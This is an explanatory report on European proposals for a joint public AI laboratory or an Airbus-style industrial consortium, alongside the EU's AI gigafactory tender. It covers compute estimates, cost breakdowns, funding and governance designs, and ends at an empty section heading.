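# European plans for a joint AI laboratory and the EU's AI gigafactories

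## What a frontier model needs and how the EU spends money on computing

Since 2018, European scientists, think tanks and politicians have proposed that European states develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) together. Some want a public laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, while others want a group of companies like Airbus, the aircraft maker. The European Union has mostly bought computing instead. It pays for supercomputers that researchers and companies share, and in July 2026 it opened a tender for up to seven far larger sites called AI gigafactories. A joint laboratory followed only on 2 December 2026, when seven states and the European Commission launched the non-profit European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with more than €1 billion to start, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026).

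*CERN for AI*, a proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from the think tank International Center for Future Generations, called for €30–35 billion over three years for an institution that would train its own models at the level of the world's best. The gigafactories will give the EU only hours on somebody else's machines, or "AI compute access time" in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). EuroHPC JU, or EuroHPC for short, is the joint undertaking through which the EU and its member states buy computers together. The people who would use those hours to train a model, and their plan for doing so, have to come from elsewhere.

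Twelve European states founded CERN by treaty in the early 1950s. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and their physicists share one accelerator complex, whose main machine today is the 27-kilometre Large Hadron Collider. CERN publishes its results and does not rely on product sales for funding.

Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership of French and West German manufacturers, and Spanish and British firms joined later. Their governments lent money for new aircraft and expected Airbus to repay it from sales. The partners became a single company in 2001.

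A "CERN for AI" is a publicly governed laboratory that states fund jointly, though proposals differ on what it would do. An "Airbus for AI" is a state-backed consortium of European companies that sells AI in competition with American and Chinese firms.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in the world at the time. A model that met this standard in 2024 falls far short of it now.

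Developers train a frontier model on a very large amount of text, code and images. They repeatedly adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the data well. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both use the same kinds of chip, but training occupies thousands of them on one task for months, whereas inference splits into small jobs that a company can spread over many sites.

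Most of the chips are graphics processors, or GPUs, and most come from the American company NVIDIA. Meta used 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large 2024 model, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre. With 100,000 chips on one job, some hardware fails about every half-hour, and few people have experience keeping a training run going through such failures.

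Chips differ so much in speed that their number alone is a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the quantity of other chips that matches the performance of one H100. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) for the gigafactories count one NVIDIA B200 as 3.2 H100s and one chip in NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin racks as 7.26. A site could therefore reach 100,000 H100-equivalents with fewer than 14,000 Vera Rubin chips. JUPITER, in Germany, the most powerful of the EU's existing AI supercomputers, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents on the same scale.

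These rates somewhat overstate how fast new chips train models. EuroHPC averages speed over several number formats, from 32-bit down to 4-bit, and gives the 4-bit formats 22.5% of the weight. The H100 has no native 4-bit mode, so it scores zero for those formats. But 4-bit arithmetic is mainly useful for inference. Erben and colleagues described 16-bit as the standard for training in 2025, with 8-bit showing promise. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents, counted this way, would probably train a model more slowly than a hundred thousand actual H100s running in 16-bit.

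A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one chip, of any type. The participating countries plan to give EFAI 100 million GPU-hours a year. A chip running constantly provides 8,760 GPU-hours a year, so this is equivalent to about 11,400 chips in constant use.

EuroHPC JU wants a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents to have 150 megawatts of electricity for its computing load, unless the bidder can justify less. Training also requires large amounts of data, even for small models. One of the Commission's published examples is a language model with only 600 million parameters, which its developer trained on 36 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Developers now also generate training data with other models, which takes more computing.

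Staff may be harder to get than any of this. Juijn and colleagues found that 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe stayed to work there, and more than 13% left for the United States. They suspect that Europe keeps a smaller proportion of the very best, to whom companies such as Google DeepMind have offered millions of dollars in stock.

Chip counts don't show the largest cost of developing a model, which is experiments. Before starting the run that produces a named model, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates data and trains versions that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare the estimated cost of final training runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at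 the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. On those figures, a laboratory needs a research computing budget of roughly four to ten times the cost of the final run.

Three companies are a small sample, and Denain and Wu put wide error bars on each estimate. The shares are also of spending, and because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the split in computing operations is less lopsided. A latecomer might save money by copying what already works, which fits MiniMax's higher share but not Z.ai's. Still, all three companies spent most of the money on something other than the final run, so a European plan that paid only for that run would leave most of the cost unfunded.

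The sums have grown since. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development.

### Two formulas for computing

Two formulas can be used to compare a model with a site. Both count floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Commission (2025) published both in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, because the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

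The first formula estimates how much computing a model needs:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, according to Erben and colleagues. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Inference needs only the first two.

One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

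Many newer large models are split into parts and use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For these models, only the active parameters count in the formula. The formula also omits the extra operations that very long texts require, though the difference was small for Llama 3.1 405B, where the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

Generated data complicate the count more. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants the computing for all 100 included, which the formula alone would miss. But the Commission excludes experiments that only taught the developer's staff something. A model's official training compute therefore leaves out much of what Denain and Wu found to be the larger part of spending.

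The second formula gives what a site can supply:

**available compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds**

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion (nearly 10¹⁵) operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. No training run reaches that peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. Erben and colleagues report that language models usually reach 20% to 60% of it. Denain and Wu assumed only 15% to 35% for the Chinese companies, because the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, has the same peak but reaches a smaller share of it. They assumed an even lower share for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

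Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak for two days, or 172,800 seconds. They would perform 1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 172,800, or about 6.8 × 10²² FLOP. That is just short of what the small model above needs, so training it would take another five hours. The whole run would use about 53,000 GPU-hours and cost between about $80,000 and $160,000 at the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume.

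Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 500 times as much computing. On Meta's 16,384 chips, again at 40%, the formula gives about 68 days, in line with the two to four months that Erben and colleagues report for leading models.

A developer can make up for a small site only a little by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but runs longer than roughly nine months don't make economic sense. Beyond that point, more computing has to come from more chips, faster chips or better use of them.

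Neither formula is exact. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and Erben and colleagues cite work in which the two methods differed by up to a factor of two when some inputs were guesses. The estimates are good enough to show that a site is ten times too small, but not to decide close cases.

### Who proposes, who pays and who buys

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and budgets and manages the resulting programmes, but it has little money of its own. The EU budget is about 1% of the Union's income, while spending by national governments adds up to nearly half. Public money on the scale that Juijn and colleagues asked for is mostly held by national governments, and each answers to its own parliament for how it spends its share.

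EuroHPC combines the two kinds of money. Its members include the EU and the Participating States, which are countries that can help pay for its purchases. Some of them are outside the EU. For the gigafactories, 18 member states signed a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. EuroHPC then runs the competition and signs the contracts on everyone's behalf.

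Under the agreement, a state must promise its share of the funding before the winners are known, as EuroHPC JU explained to governments before the tender opened. If EuroHPC selects a site on the state's territory, the state must pay at least as much as the EU does. Otherwise it owes nothing, though it may still buy computing time at a site in another country.

In November 2026 EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for the medium-sized gigafactories to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments.

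Private investors are to provide most of the funding. Agence Europe put their contribution at at least €20 billion, and the public contribution, from European and national money combined, at up to €10 billion. The public contribution could be much lower than €10 billion because of the EU's long-term budget.

That budget, officially the Multiannual Financial Framework, sets ceilings on EU spending for seven years. Every member government must agree to it, and the European Parliament must consent. The current one ends in 2027. EuroHPC can commit money under it now and pay that money out over the following years, as it intends to do during the first five years of each gigafactory's service. It can't yet commit money from the next budget, which does not exist yet.

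The EU has firmly committed about €1 billion to the gigafactories, as Open Future noted in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) on the day of the call's launch. The tender specifications allow for up to €4 billion more in a second phase, if the next EU budget provides it. Four-fifths of the EU's maximum contribution therefore depends on that budget, as does the national funding that would match it.

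The EU's next budget is to run from 2028 to 2034 and total nearly €2 trillion, according to the Council of the EU's *The EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034* (2026). Heads of government failed to agree on it in late November 2026 and will resume negotiations on 17 and 18 December, as Europa Press reported in *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. Governments are now negotiating spending ceilings that will apply until 2034. Even with a quick agreement, a laboratory that had to keep up with that growth would need more than almost any amount they could set today.

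## Proposals for a European public AI laboratory, 2018 to 2025

The earliest proposals came from professors who were losing colleagues to American companies. They asked for far less money than a frontier developer spends, and they were more concerned with keeping researchers than with obtaining computers.

### Laboratories to keep researchers in Europe

On 24 April 2018, machine-learning researchers published an open letter proposing a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS, 2018). They wrote that US companies were continuously trying to hire virtually all the top people at Europe's leading centres. The Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018) likened the plan to CERN, which European states had founded partly to stop physicists leaving for the United States.

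The signatories modelled ELLIS's legal structure on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, an intergovernmental organisation with sites in several countries. ELLIS would have a lab at the best academic site in each partner country, and the host country would pay for it. Each lab might need about €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million within ten years. Ten labs would therefore have cost about €1 billion to equip and eventually €300 million a year to run. To keep national politics out of hiring, researchers from other countries would choose each lab's fellows.

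The signatories wanted to start that same year, but they began with a fellowship programme and a scheme for PhD students to divide their time between two cities, neither of which needed agreement between governments. By the kick-off meeting in Montreal, they planned physical labs in a handful of countries, according to Science|Business' *New artificial intelligence lab aims to keep top minds in Europe*.

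In June 2018, a broader group of AI researchers published a plan for a Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE). *A European Vision for AI*, by Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, called for covering the whole field, including logic, planning and robotics. The ELLIS group endorsed the plan but kept its own focus on machine learning, which it considered the best route to human-level AI. ELLIS chose better on that point, since today's frontier models are all products of machine learning.

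CLAIRE would link existing labs in a network and add one new building, the Hub, which researchers would visit for limited periods. The Hub would employ programmers and technicians but no permanent scientists, so that it would not draw them away from the labs it served. CLAIRE wanted it to have a "Google-scale" computing centre, robotics labs, and test sites for self-driving vehicles and farm machinery. In Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’*, Hoos later spoke of an institute hosting up to 800 researchers.

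The 2018 call deliberately left CLAIRE's organisation and financing open. A companion paper put the cost at about ten times that of an EU "flagship", a type of research project that received roughly €1 billion over ten years. On that estimate, CLAIRE would cost about €1 billion a year, a little less than CERN's annual budget.

Five years later, CLAIRE wanted much more. In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, CLAIRE and euRobotics' *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called for roughly €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029, or €16.7 billion a year, about 12 times CERN's annual budget. The new goal was for European citizens, companies and public bodies to have trustworthy European alternatives to systems such as ChatGPT by 2030. The plan still included a central facility with visiting researchers, but the facility now had to support something close to an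 industry.

### The Commission adopts the comparison

In March 2024 the Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" to help scientists use AI, a narrower aim than CLAIRE's. CEPS's *Towards a European large-scale initiative on Artificial Intelligence* lists it as one of several plans.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took up the comparison in July 2024, in the political guidelines for her second term. She promised a European AI Research Council through which Europe would combine its resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN", as quoted in Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*. She did not say whether the council would be a laboratory, like CERN, or would award grants to scientists at other institutions, like the existing European Research Council. She also did not say how much money she wanted to pool.

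Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report on Europe's competitiveness that September. He presented CERN as a model of coordination between member states, according to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*, but for new research programmes he favoured the methods of DARPA, the American defence research agency formerly called ARPA. DARPA hires talented programme managers and lets them spend with little interference. Its budget was $4.1 billion a year. The nearest EU equivalent, the early-stage technology fund Pathfinder, had €256 million for 2024.

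### The Centre for Future Generations' design

Juijn and colleagues published their €30–35 billion proposal in September 2024, between von der Leyen's guidelines and Draghi's report. Their think tank is now called the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). A second report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, early 2025), set out the laboratory's legal form and governance.

In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the International Centre for Future Generations (CFG) presented its plan as bolder than earlier proposals, which it dismissed as narrowly focused on AI in science and academia. That was a fair description of the scientific advisers' plan, but CLAIRE and euRobotics had already proposed building systems for everyone and had asked for about three times as much money as CFG.

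The proposals are clearer about the laboratory's cost than about how directly it would compete with OpenAI or Google. Juijn and colleagues advised against trying to beat American companies using the same methods, because those companies have more experience, better infrastructure and years of confidential know-how. They proposed that the laboratory instead run three to ten programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour. They also wanted it to match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026 and to train large general-purpose models for revenue and practice. They reasoned that any approach that worked would need a great deal of computing to become competitive. Petropoulos and colleagues proposed an institution that could eventually improve on the world's most advanced systems.

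Each programme would last five to seven years under a director with wide freedom to hire and award grants. Candidates for director would first spend three months refining their plan and defending it before outside experts. Some programmes would pay researchers at universities and companies across Europe, which would let more countries benefit. Permanent teams at a central site would run the others, including the training of large models and any sensitive work. At least a quarter of the computing and staff budget would go to basic research on making AI reliable, so that quick applications could not use up the whole budget.

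CFG proposed that a board of government representatives, one per member country, appoint the executive director and decide strategy. Countries that paid more would have more votes, and major decisions would need a large majority. A Commission representative might hold an extra seat and break ties. Two panels of independent experts would advise the board, and companies could advise but not vote. CFG wanted politicians rather than scientists on the board because it expected governments to try to influence the laboratory anyway and preferred them to do so openly.

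Membership would come in two tiers. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to sensitive work, while partial members would join only the less sensitive programmes. The founders would include a few countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

CFG commissioned a study of possible legal forms from The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation. The study compared six existing types of institution and recommended a joint undertaking, the legal form of EuroHPC. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU create such bodies to carry out its research programmes. The Commission proposes a regulation and national ministers adopt it in the Council after consulting the European Parliament, so national parliaments do not have to ratify it. A joint undertaking can take money from companies, admit countries outside the EU, and do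 commercial work as well as research.

### What the €31.5 billion would pay for

Juijn and colleagues based their estimate on 200,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 "superchips", each of which combines two B200 AI chips with an ordinary processor. They published their assumptions and results, so readers can redo the calculation.

| Item, over three years | Assumption | Published, € billion | Recalculated, € billion |
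|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 each | 13 | 13.00 |
| Connections between chips | 28% and 15% of the chip cost | 5 | 5.59 |
| Buildings, power and cooling | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | 6.5 | 6.58 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | 4.5 | 4.50 |
| Other operations | Lump sum | 1 | 1.00 |
| Electricity | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, 80% use, 25% extra for cooling and losses | 1.5 | 0.86 |
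| Total | | 31.5 | 31.53 |

The published electricity bill is about €0.6 billion too high and the connections are about €0.6 billion too low, so the errors cancel.

The power figure of 2.35 kilowatts per superchip is a bigger weakness, because NVIDIA's standard rack of 36 superchips draws about 120 kilowatts, or 3.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, the site would need about 670 megawatts. At CFG's prices, the extra power would add roughly €3 billion for construction and electricity and bring the total to almost €35 billion, the top of the range. Doubling the price of electricity would add only a little over €1 billion.

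The cost of computing still looks reasonable in 2026. Excluding staff, the budget is €27 billion for 400,000 B200 chips over three years, or about €2.60 per chip per hour. If the chips are in use 80% of the time, that becomes €3.20 per hour of use. Denain and Wu's range for renting chips was $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, but EuroHPC counts a B200 as 3.2 of the older H100s. CFG also charged the full cost of the buildings to the first three years, although they would last much longer.

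EuroHPC counts 400,000 B200s as 1.28 million H100-equivalents. About 176,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips could supply the same computing power. The same budget would therefore probably buy more computing in 2026 than Juijn and colleagues expected, unless the price per chip has risen as fast as performance.

But the leading developers now spend far more than they did in 2024. CFG's laboratory would cost about €10.5 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Some of that pays for running models for customers, which CFG would mostly leave to other companies. Even if only a third went to research and development, that would be about $13 billion a year, roughly CFG's entire annual budget, including salaries. Anthropic would also concentrate its money on one family of models, while CFG's laboratory would divide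 its computing among up to ten programmes. A sum that might have made Europe competitive in 2026 would now pay for a large laboratory some way behind the leaders.

CFG budgeted for a whole computing centre rather than a single training run, which leaves room for the experiments that take most of a developer's computing. However, the budget funds only three years of programmes that last five to seven. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledged that the laboratory would need long-term commitments, partly because AI chips last only about four years.

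Nobody has identified a source of funding for the first three years either. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has about €95 billion for seven years, or €13.6 billion a year. The laboratory would need more than three-quarters of that annual amount each year. Juijn and colleagues thought it unrealistic to take this from the existing EU budget. They suggested that the EU might borrow, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic, or that governments and companies might pool funds. If the EU borrowed the money, the laboratory would have to earn enough to repay the loan.

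That fits badly with CFG's later plan for the laboratory's models. At first the laboratory would publish them for anyone to use. It would license a model to selected companies only if publishing it was too dangerous, and sell direct access only in extreme cases. It therefore couldn't earn most of its licensing income until it had built a model too dangerous to publish. Until then it could rent out spare chips or take money from companies for particular programmes, but CFG advised against relying on either.

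### CAIRNE's treaty laboratory

CLAIRE is now called CAIRNE. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that CAIRNE published a report in December 2025 calling for a treaty-based, publicly governed research centre. Hoos and Irgens, now CAIRNE's chair and deputy chair, explained the idea in a polemic against the Commission.

By then the Commission was describing its own programmes, including the gigafactories and a set of research grants for AI in science, as similar to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, objected that none of these resembled CERN, and listed what they thought had made CERN work. CERN's founding treaty secures its funding for decades. The laboratory takes only public money, and no company, single country or outside body such as the Commission controls it. Each member state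 sends one scientist and one political delegate to its council. Its work happens mainly in one place, and researchers come from all over Europe and later take home what they have learned.

Most of this describes CERN. Hoos and Irgens did not say in the article how many chips or staff the AI laboratory would have, what it would build first or what it would cost. They focused on who should control such a laboratory and how long its funding should last. CFG gave details of size and cost, but its proposed institution would depend on the EU's budget negotiations.

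| | CFG | CAIRNE |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, eventually at the frontier, with products sold by other companies | A "big science" research centre to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign AI |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years from the EU, governments and companies | Large, long-term and entirely public; no sum given by Hoos and Irgens |
| Legal basis | Joint undertaking under Article 187 | New treaty between willing states |
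| Openness | Models public at first, restricted as they become more dangerous; sensitive work for full members only | Researchers from all member states visit and take knowledge home |
| Speed | About ten months from proposal to operation, if it matched EuroHPC | Slower, because states must negotiate and ratify a treaty |

The biggest disagreement is over what role the Commission and companies should have. CFG would let the Commission propose the laboratory's founding law and perhaps hold the deciding vote, and would take industry's money without giving it a vote. Hoos and Irgens think either the Commission or companies could divert a laboratory from its purpose. The Commission's loose use of the CERN name gives them some reason to be wary of its control. But without industry's money, public funding would have to cover the whole cost, and governments have yet to promise anything near the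 sums that CFG or CLAIRE wanted.

CERN's members commit for at least seven years and may then leave, as Petropoulos and colleagues point out, so a treaty doesn't guarantee permanent funding. But leaving is a conspicuous decision by one government, whereas ministers can shrink an EU programme in each new budget. This gives a treaty a considerable advantage for a laboratory that must replace its chips about every four years.

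### Objections to copying CERN

CERN's physicists share an accelerator because no country could easily afford one alone, whereas AI researchers can rent chips from many suppliers and use them from anywhere. Hoos and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that AI had less need of a single facility, so they called their plan a distributed CERN. By 2023 their organisation, CLAIRE, had changed its view and argued that leadership in AI required "massive, unified" computing infrastructure (CLAIRE, 2023).

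Juijn and colleagues argue that a large training run needs something like a single machine, because its chips constantly exchange data and spreading them across all the member states would slow the work too much. They would accept up to five campuses with fast connections. This is a good argument for keeping the chips together, but it doesn't show that a public laboratory must own them or that its researchers must work nearby. CFG's design puts the staff in an attractive city and the chips wherever there is land and power. CFG prefers owning the chips to renting them because most large cloud companies are American. A gigafactory under European control would partly address that concern.

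The stronger case for one laboratory is therefore that it would bring together experienced researchers, who are scarce. CFG expects them to learn more from one another in one place. Hoos similarly told Times Higher Education that a central institute would provide "critical mass". The ELLIS group preferred a network of excellent labs, which can hire people who won't move to another country and doesn't require governments to agree on a single site.

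The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) cites the Alliance for Language Technologies as evidence against networks. In that alliance, 16 member states set out to train models in their own languages with less than €100 million between them. That budget would also have been too small for a frontier model built at a single site, so the case is weak evidence against networks as such. CFG has since moved towards a mixture of central and networked research. Its paper *The RAISE trilemma* recommends that RAISE, the Commission's own joint AI research scheme, have a central hub for basic research and a network of programmes across the continent. A network can probably do good basic research, but it is much less suited to building one large model, because somebody has to decide which version gets most of the chips.

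Critics also doubt that any public body can move fast enough. The main counterexample from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is EuroHPC, which began operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. The example is weaker than it looks, because EuroHPC did not become independent of the Commission until September 2020, nearly two years later. At the end of 2023 it still had only 36 staff, and it told the EU's auditors that rare specialists were hard to recruit. Petropoulos and colleagues themselves call it a cautionary tale and blame unclear governance. They propose keeping the board out of daily decisions and forbidding new layers of management without the board's permission. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* adds that the governing bodies should stop deciding by consensus, and cites the UK AI Safety Institute as a government body that became agile through strong founding leadership.

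A treaty would take longer, though perhaps not as long as CFG fears. CERN's founders signed its convention in July 1953, and it took effect in September 1954. Most of the delay in creating an AI laboratory has come before any legal procedure began. More than eight years passed between the ELLIS letter and the launch of EFAI, and for most of that time governments had not decided that they wanted a laboratory.

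*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the politically realistic version is one more laboratory trying to catch up, which would probably do little for safety. CFG's answer is that the laboratory would do research that companies neglect, but the more computing it uses for that research, the less it has for catching up.

Pay may be the hardest problem to solve. ELLIS's signatories wrote in 2018 that AI research had no shortage of funding but found it extremely difficult to attract outstanding people. They hoped to compete by offering permanent posts, academic freedom and the right to work part-time in industry. CFG budgeted an average of €500,000 per employee, which is very high for a public institution, and expected access to large computers to attract people as well. A joint undertaking can in principle set its own salaries, although EuroHPC chose to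 adopt the EU's restrictive staff rules.

Even at that average, a public laboratory could not offer the shares that make a few researchers at private companies rich. CAIRNE's visitors would keep their jobs at home, so its centre would not always have to outbid Google for them. But training a large model takes months of continuous work by people who know the system well, and a visitor may leave halfway through. CFG wanted permanent teams for that work, and would have to compete for staff with the companies it hoped to catch up with.

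## Proposals for an industrial consortium modelled on Airbus

Copying Airbus instead of CERN is attractive because a company can pay its researchers in shares and repay its backers from sales, while a public laboratory can do little of either. But people who call for an "Airbus for AI" mean different things by it. Some want one merged company that develops models. Others want a subsidised European supply chain, with separate companies making everything from chips to applications. Politicians have also pressed for something like a purchasing alliance, in which large companies and public bodies would promise to buy European AI.

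### Who has called for it

The economy ministers of France and Germany, Bruno Le Maire and Peter Altmaier, wanted to build a supply chain for AI. On 28 August 2019 they announced that they would follow the model of the Battery Alliance, according to Agence Europe's *Peter Altmaier and Bruno Le Maire want to create an “Airbus of artificial intelligence”*. The Commission had started that alliance in 2017 to build a European battery industry, from raw materials to recycling. Its companies stayed separate, and governments subsidised their factories.

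Later writers used the name more loosely. euRobotics' *Moonshot proposal* lists Airbus, CERN and the European Space Agency as evidence that large joint efforts can succeed, although only Airbus has to compete for sales. In April 2024, Valero and Crespo argued in the Spanish newspaper El País for an "AIbus", a large European AI company. The Fondation Concorde, a French think tank, proposed an AI Airbus in February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris. In *The Concorde Foundation proposes an AI Airbus*, Szczepanski (2025) thought the foundation was struggling to come up with original ideas.

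The most detailed plan came from a group that included Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge. In April, *Europe needs ‘Airbus for AI’ to ensure digital sovereignty* (Coyle, 2025) called for a commercially driven project led by the EU. By August, *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) had extended the plan beyond Europe, proposing a "Public AI Company" that would also include countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea.

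Each country would nominate a developer, either a private company such as France's Mistral or a public laboratory such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The joint company would train the basic models, allocate computing power and sell everything under one brand. The national members would adapt the models to their own languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly Airbus's aircraft. Tan and colleagues left the legal form open, which could be a full merger, a cooperative or a looser federation. They recommended starting with four laboratories rather than twenty.

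Governments have called for purchases of European technology without mentioning Airbus. Science|Business reported that in November 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told public authorities and industry to "stop being naïve" and support European AI. In September 2026, France and the Netherlands called in a joint text for policies that create "predictable European demand" for technology, and for European action on developing frontier models and getting access to them (Government of the Netherlands, 2026).

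### How well the Airbus method fits AI

At Airbus, the partners contributed money and factories, governments carried much of the early risk, and the group sold one range of aircraft worldwide. In an AI consortium, the partners would contribute capital, data and orders.

Capital for an AI consortium is harder to find than it was for aircraft. Tan and colleagues put the cost of developing Boeing's 747 in the 1960s at $10–20 billion in today's money, and such programmes could bankrupt a manufacturer. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure every three to six months, though part of that spending serves existing customers. A frontier model also falls behind within months, while Boeing kept building 747s until 2022.

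AI models can lose their customers much sooner than aircraft, which is a problem for the repayable loans through which governments shared Airbus's risk. Ignoring interest, a €2 billion loan for an aircraft that sells for 20 years would require repayments from sales of about €8 million a month. The same loan for a model that customers abandon after 18 months would require about €111 million a month.

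States could instead buy shares in the developer, since its code, data and experience carry over from one model to the next. Tan and colleagues suggest this as one option. But a shareholder in a frontier developer has to expect repeated requests for money, each probably larger than the last. Anthropic's roughly fourfold annual growth in computing spending suggests that Tan and colleagues were wrong to think in 2025 that speculative investment in training frontier models was tapering off and would leave room for a public competitor.

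Data is the partners' most distinctive contribution. Airbus and BMW have design files, test results and records from machines in service that no American AI company can collect from the web. These are valuable for a model that designs wings or simulates crashes, but add much less to a general-purpose model. Companies also want to choose who sees their data. *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, a May 2026 statement by the chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens, asks the EU to preserve their "contractual freedom" in sharing data and to let them protect their intellectual property.

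Early orders are harder to arrange for AI than they were for Airbus in the 1960s. Most of Airbus's potential customers were national airlines that governments could influence, whereas AI has hundreds of millions of users. Tan and colleagues recommend that governments commit in advance to buying the company's models, which is inconsistent with their conclusion in an appendix that industrial policy for AI must rely on supply because demand is so dispersed. Public services are still a large customer, so advance orders could help a developer through its first years, but they could not make it a world leader.

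Customers can also switch AI models easily. An airline keeps an aircraft for decades and trains its pilots and mechanics on it, whereas a software company that pays for a model by use can often switch to another within days. This would help a European newcomer with a better model, but a newcomer that fell behind would quickly lose customers. French users evidently did not choose a chatbot out of patriotism. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the French market in mid-2025, while ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market, according to Tan and colleagues.

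Airbus kept its member governments interested by dividing the work. Germany built fuselages, Britain wings and Spain tail sections, and France handled avionics and final assembly. A language model can't be split into parts that different countries build separately. Tan and colleagues would instead divide the work by task, with some members training the base model and others testing it, adapting it or running it for users. The countries without the main training run would get the less prestigious jobs, and the plan rules out permanent national quotas, which might have compensated them. A chip-to-application supply chain is easier to divide, because design offices, data centres and factories can go to different countries. But it could succeed commercially without any member training a frontier model.

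The last step is to sell one product worldwide. Tan and colleagues want "one API, not twenty" (an API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model). That would let the partners spread the cost of training over many more customers. Distribution over the internet is cheap, but it also exposes the product to every competitor at once, including free open models that anyone can download and build on. Boeing's rivals in 1965 had no comparable way to copy the 707.

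Tan and colleagues would therefore begin with existing open models. They propose a three-month pilot with ten people and about 100,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $150,000. The pilot would use less than twice the computing needed to train the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's example. It could test whether customers want the product and whether the laboratories can work together, but it could not support their prediction that a consortium would "immediately" become a contender among frontier developers.

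### Alliances of large companies

Sixty large companies, including Airbus, Siemens, L'Oréal and Mistral, already have an alliance, the EU AI Champions Initiative, which they launched in February 2025. Agence Europe's *60 major companies join forces to help European AI take off* describes its purpose as coordinating work on technology, industry, capital and policy, and its members asked for much simpler regulation. According to the Belgian broadcaster BRF, they wanted to bring AI into European industry, and more than 20 international investors intended to put €150 billion into European AI projects over the following years. The members would need to sign orders for the group to become a purchasing alliance.

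Airbus, one of the members, has gone further by signing a partnership with Mistral on 28 May to use AI across its aircraft, helicopter, defence and space businesses, including for confidential military work (Airbus, 2026). Such contracts give a European developer revenue and difficult problems to practise on. But a customer like Airbus needs secure models that work on its own data, and may not need the world's most capable general model.

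The seven chief executives' companies together spend more than €40 billion a year on research and development, for everything from chipmaking machines to mobile networks. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure alone, annualised from the third quarter of 2026, was almost as much. The companies could fund a serious AI laboratory together, but to fund a frontier developer they would have to give up much of their other research.

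### The envoy's blueprint

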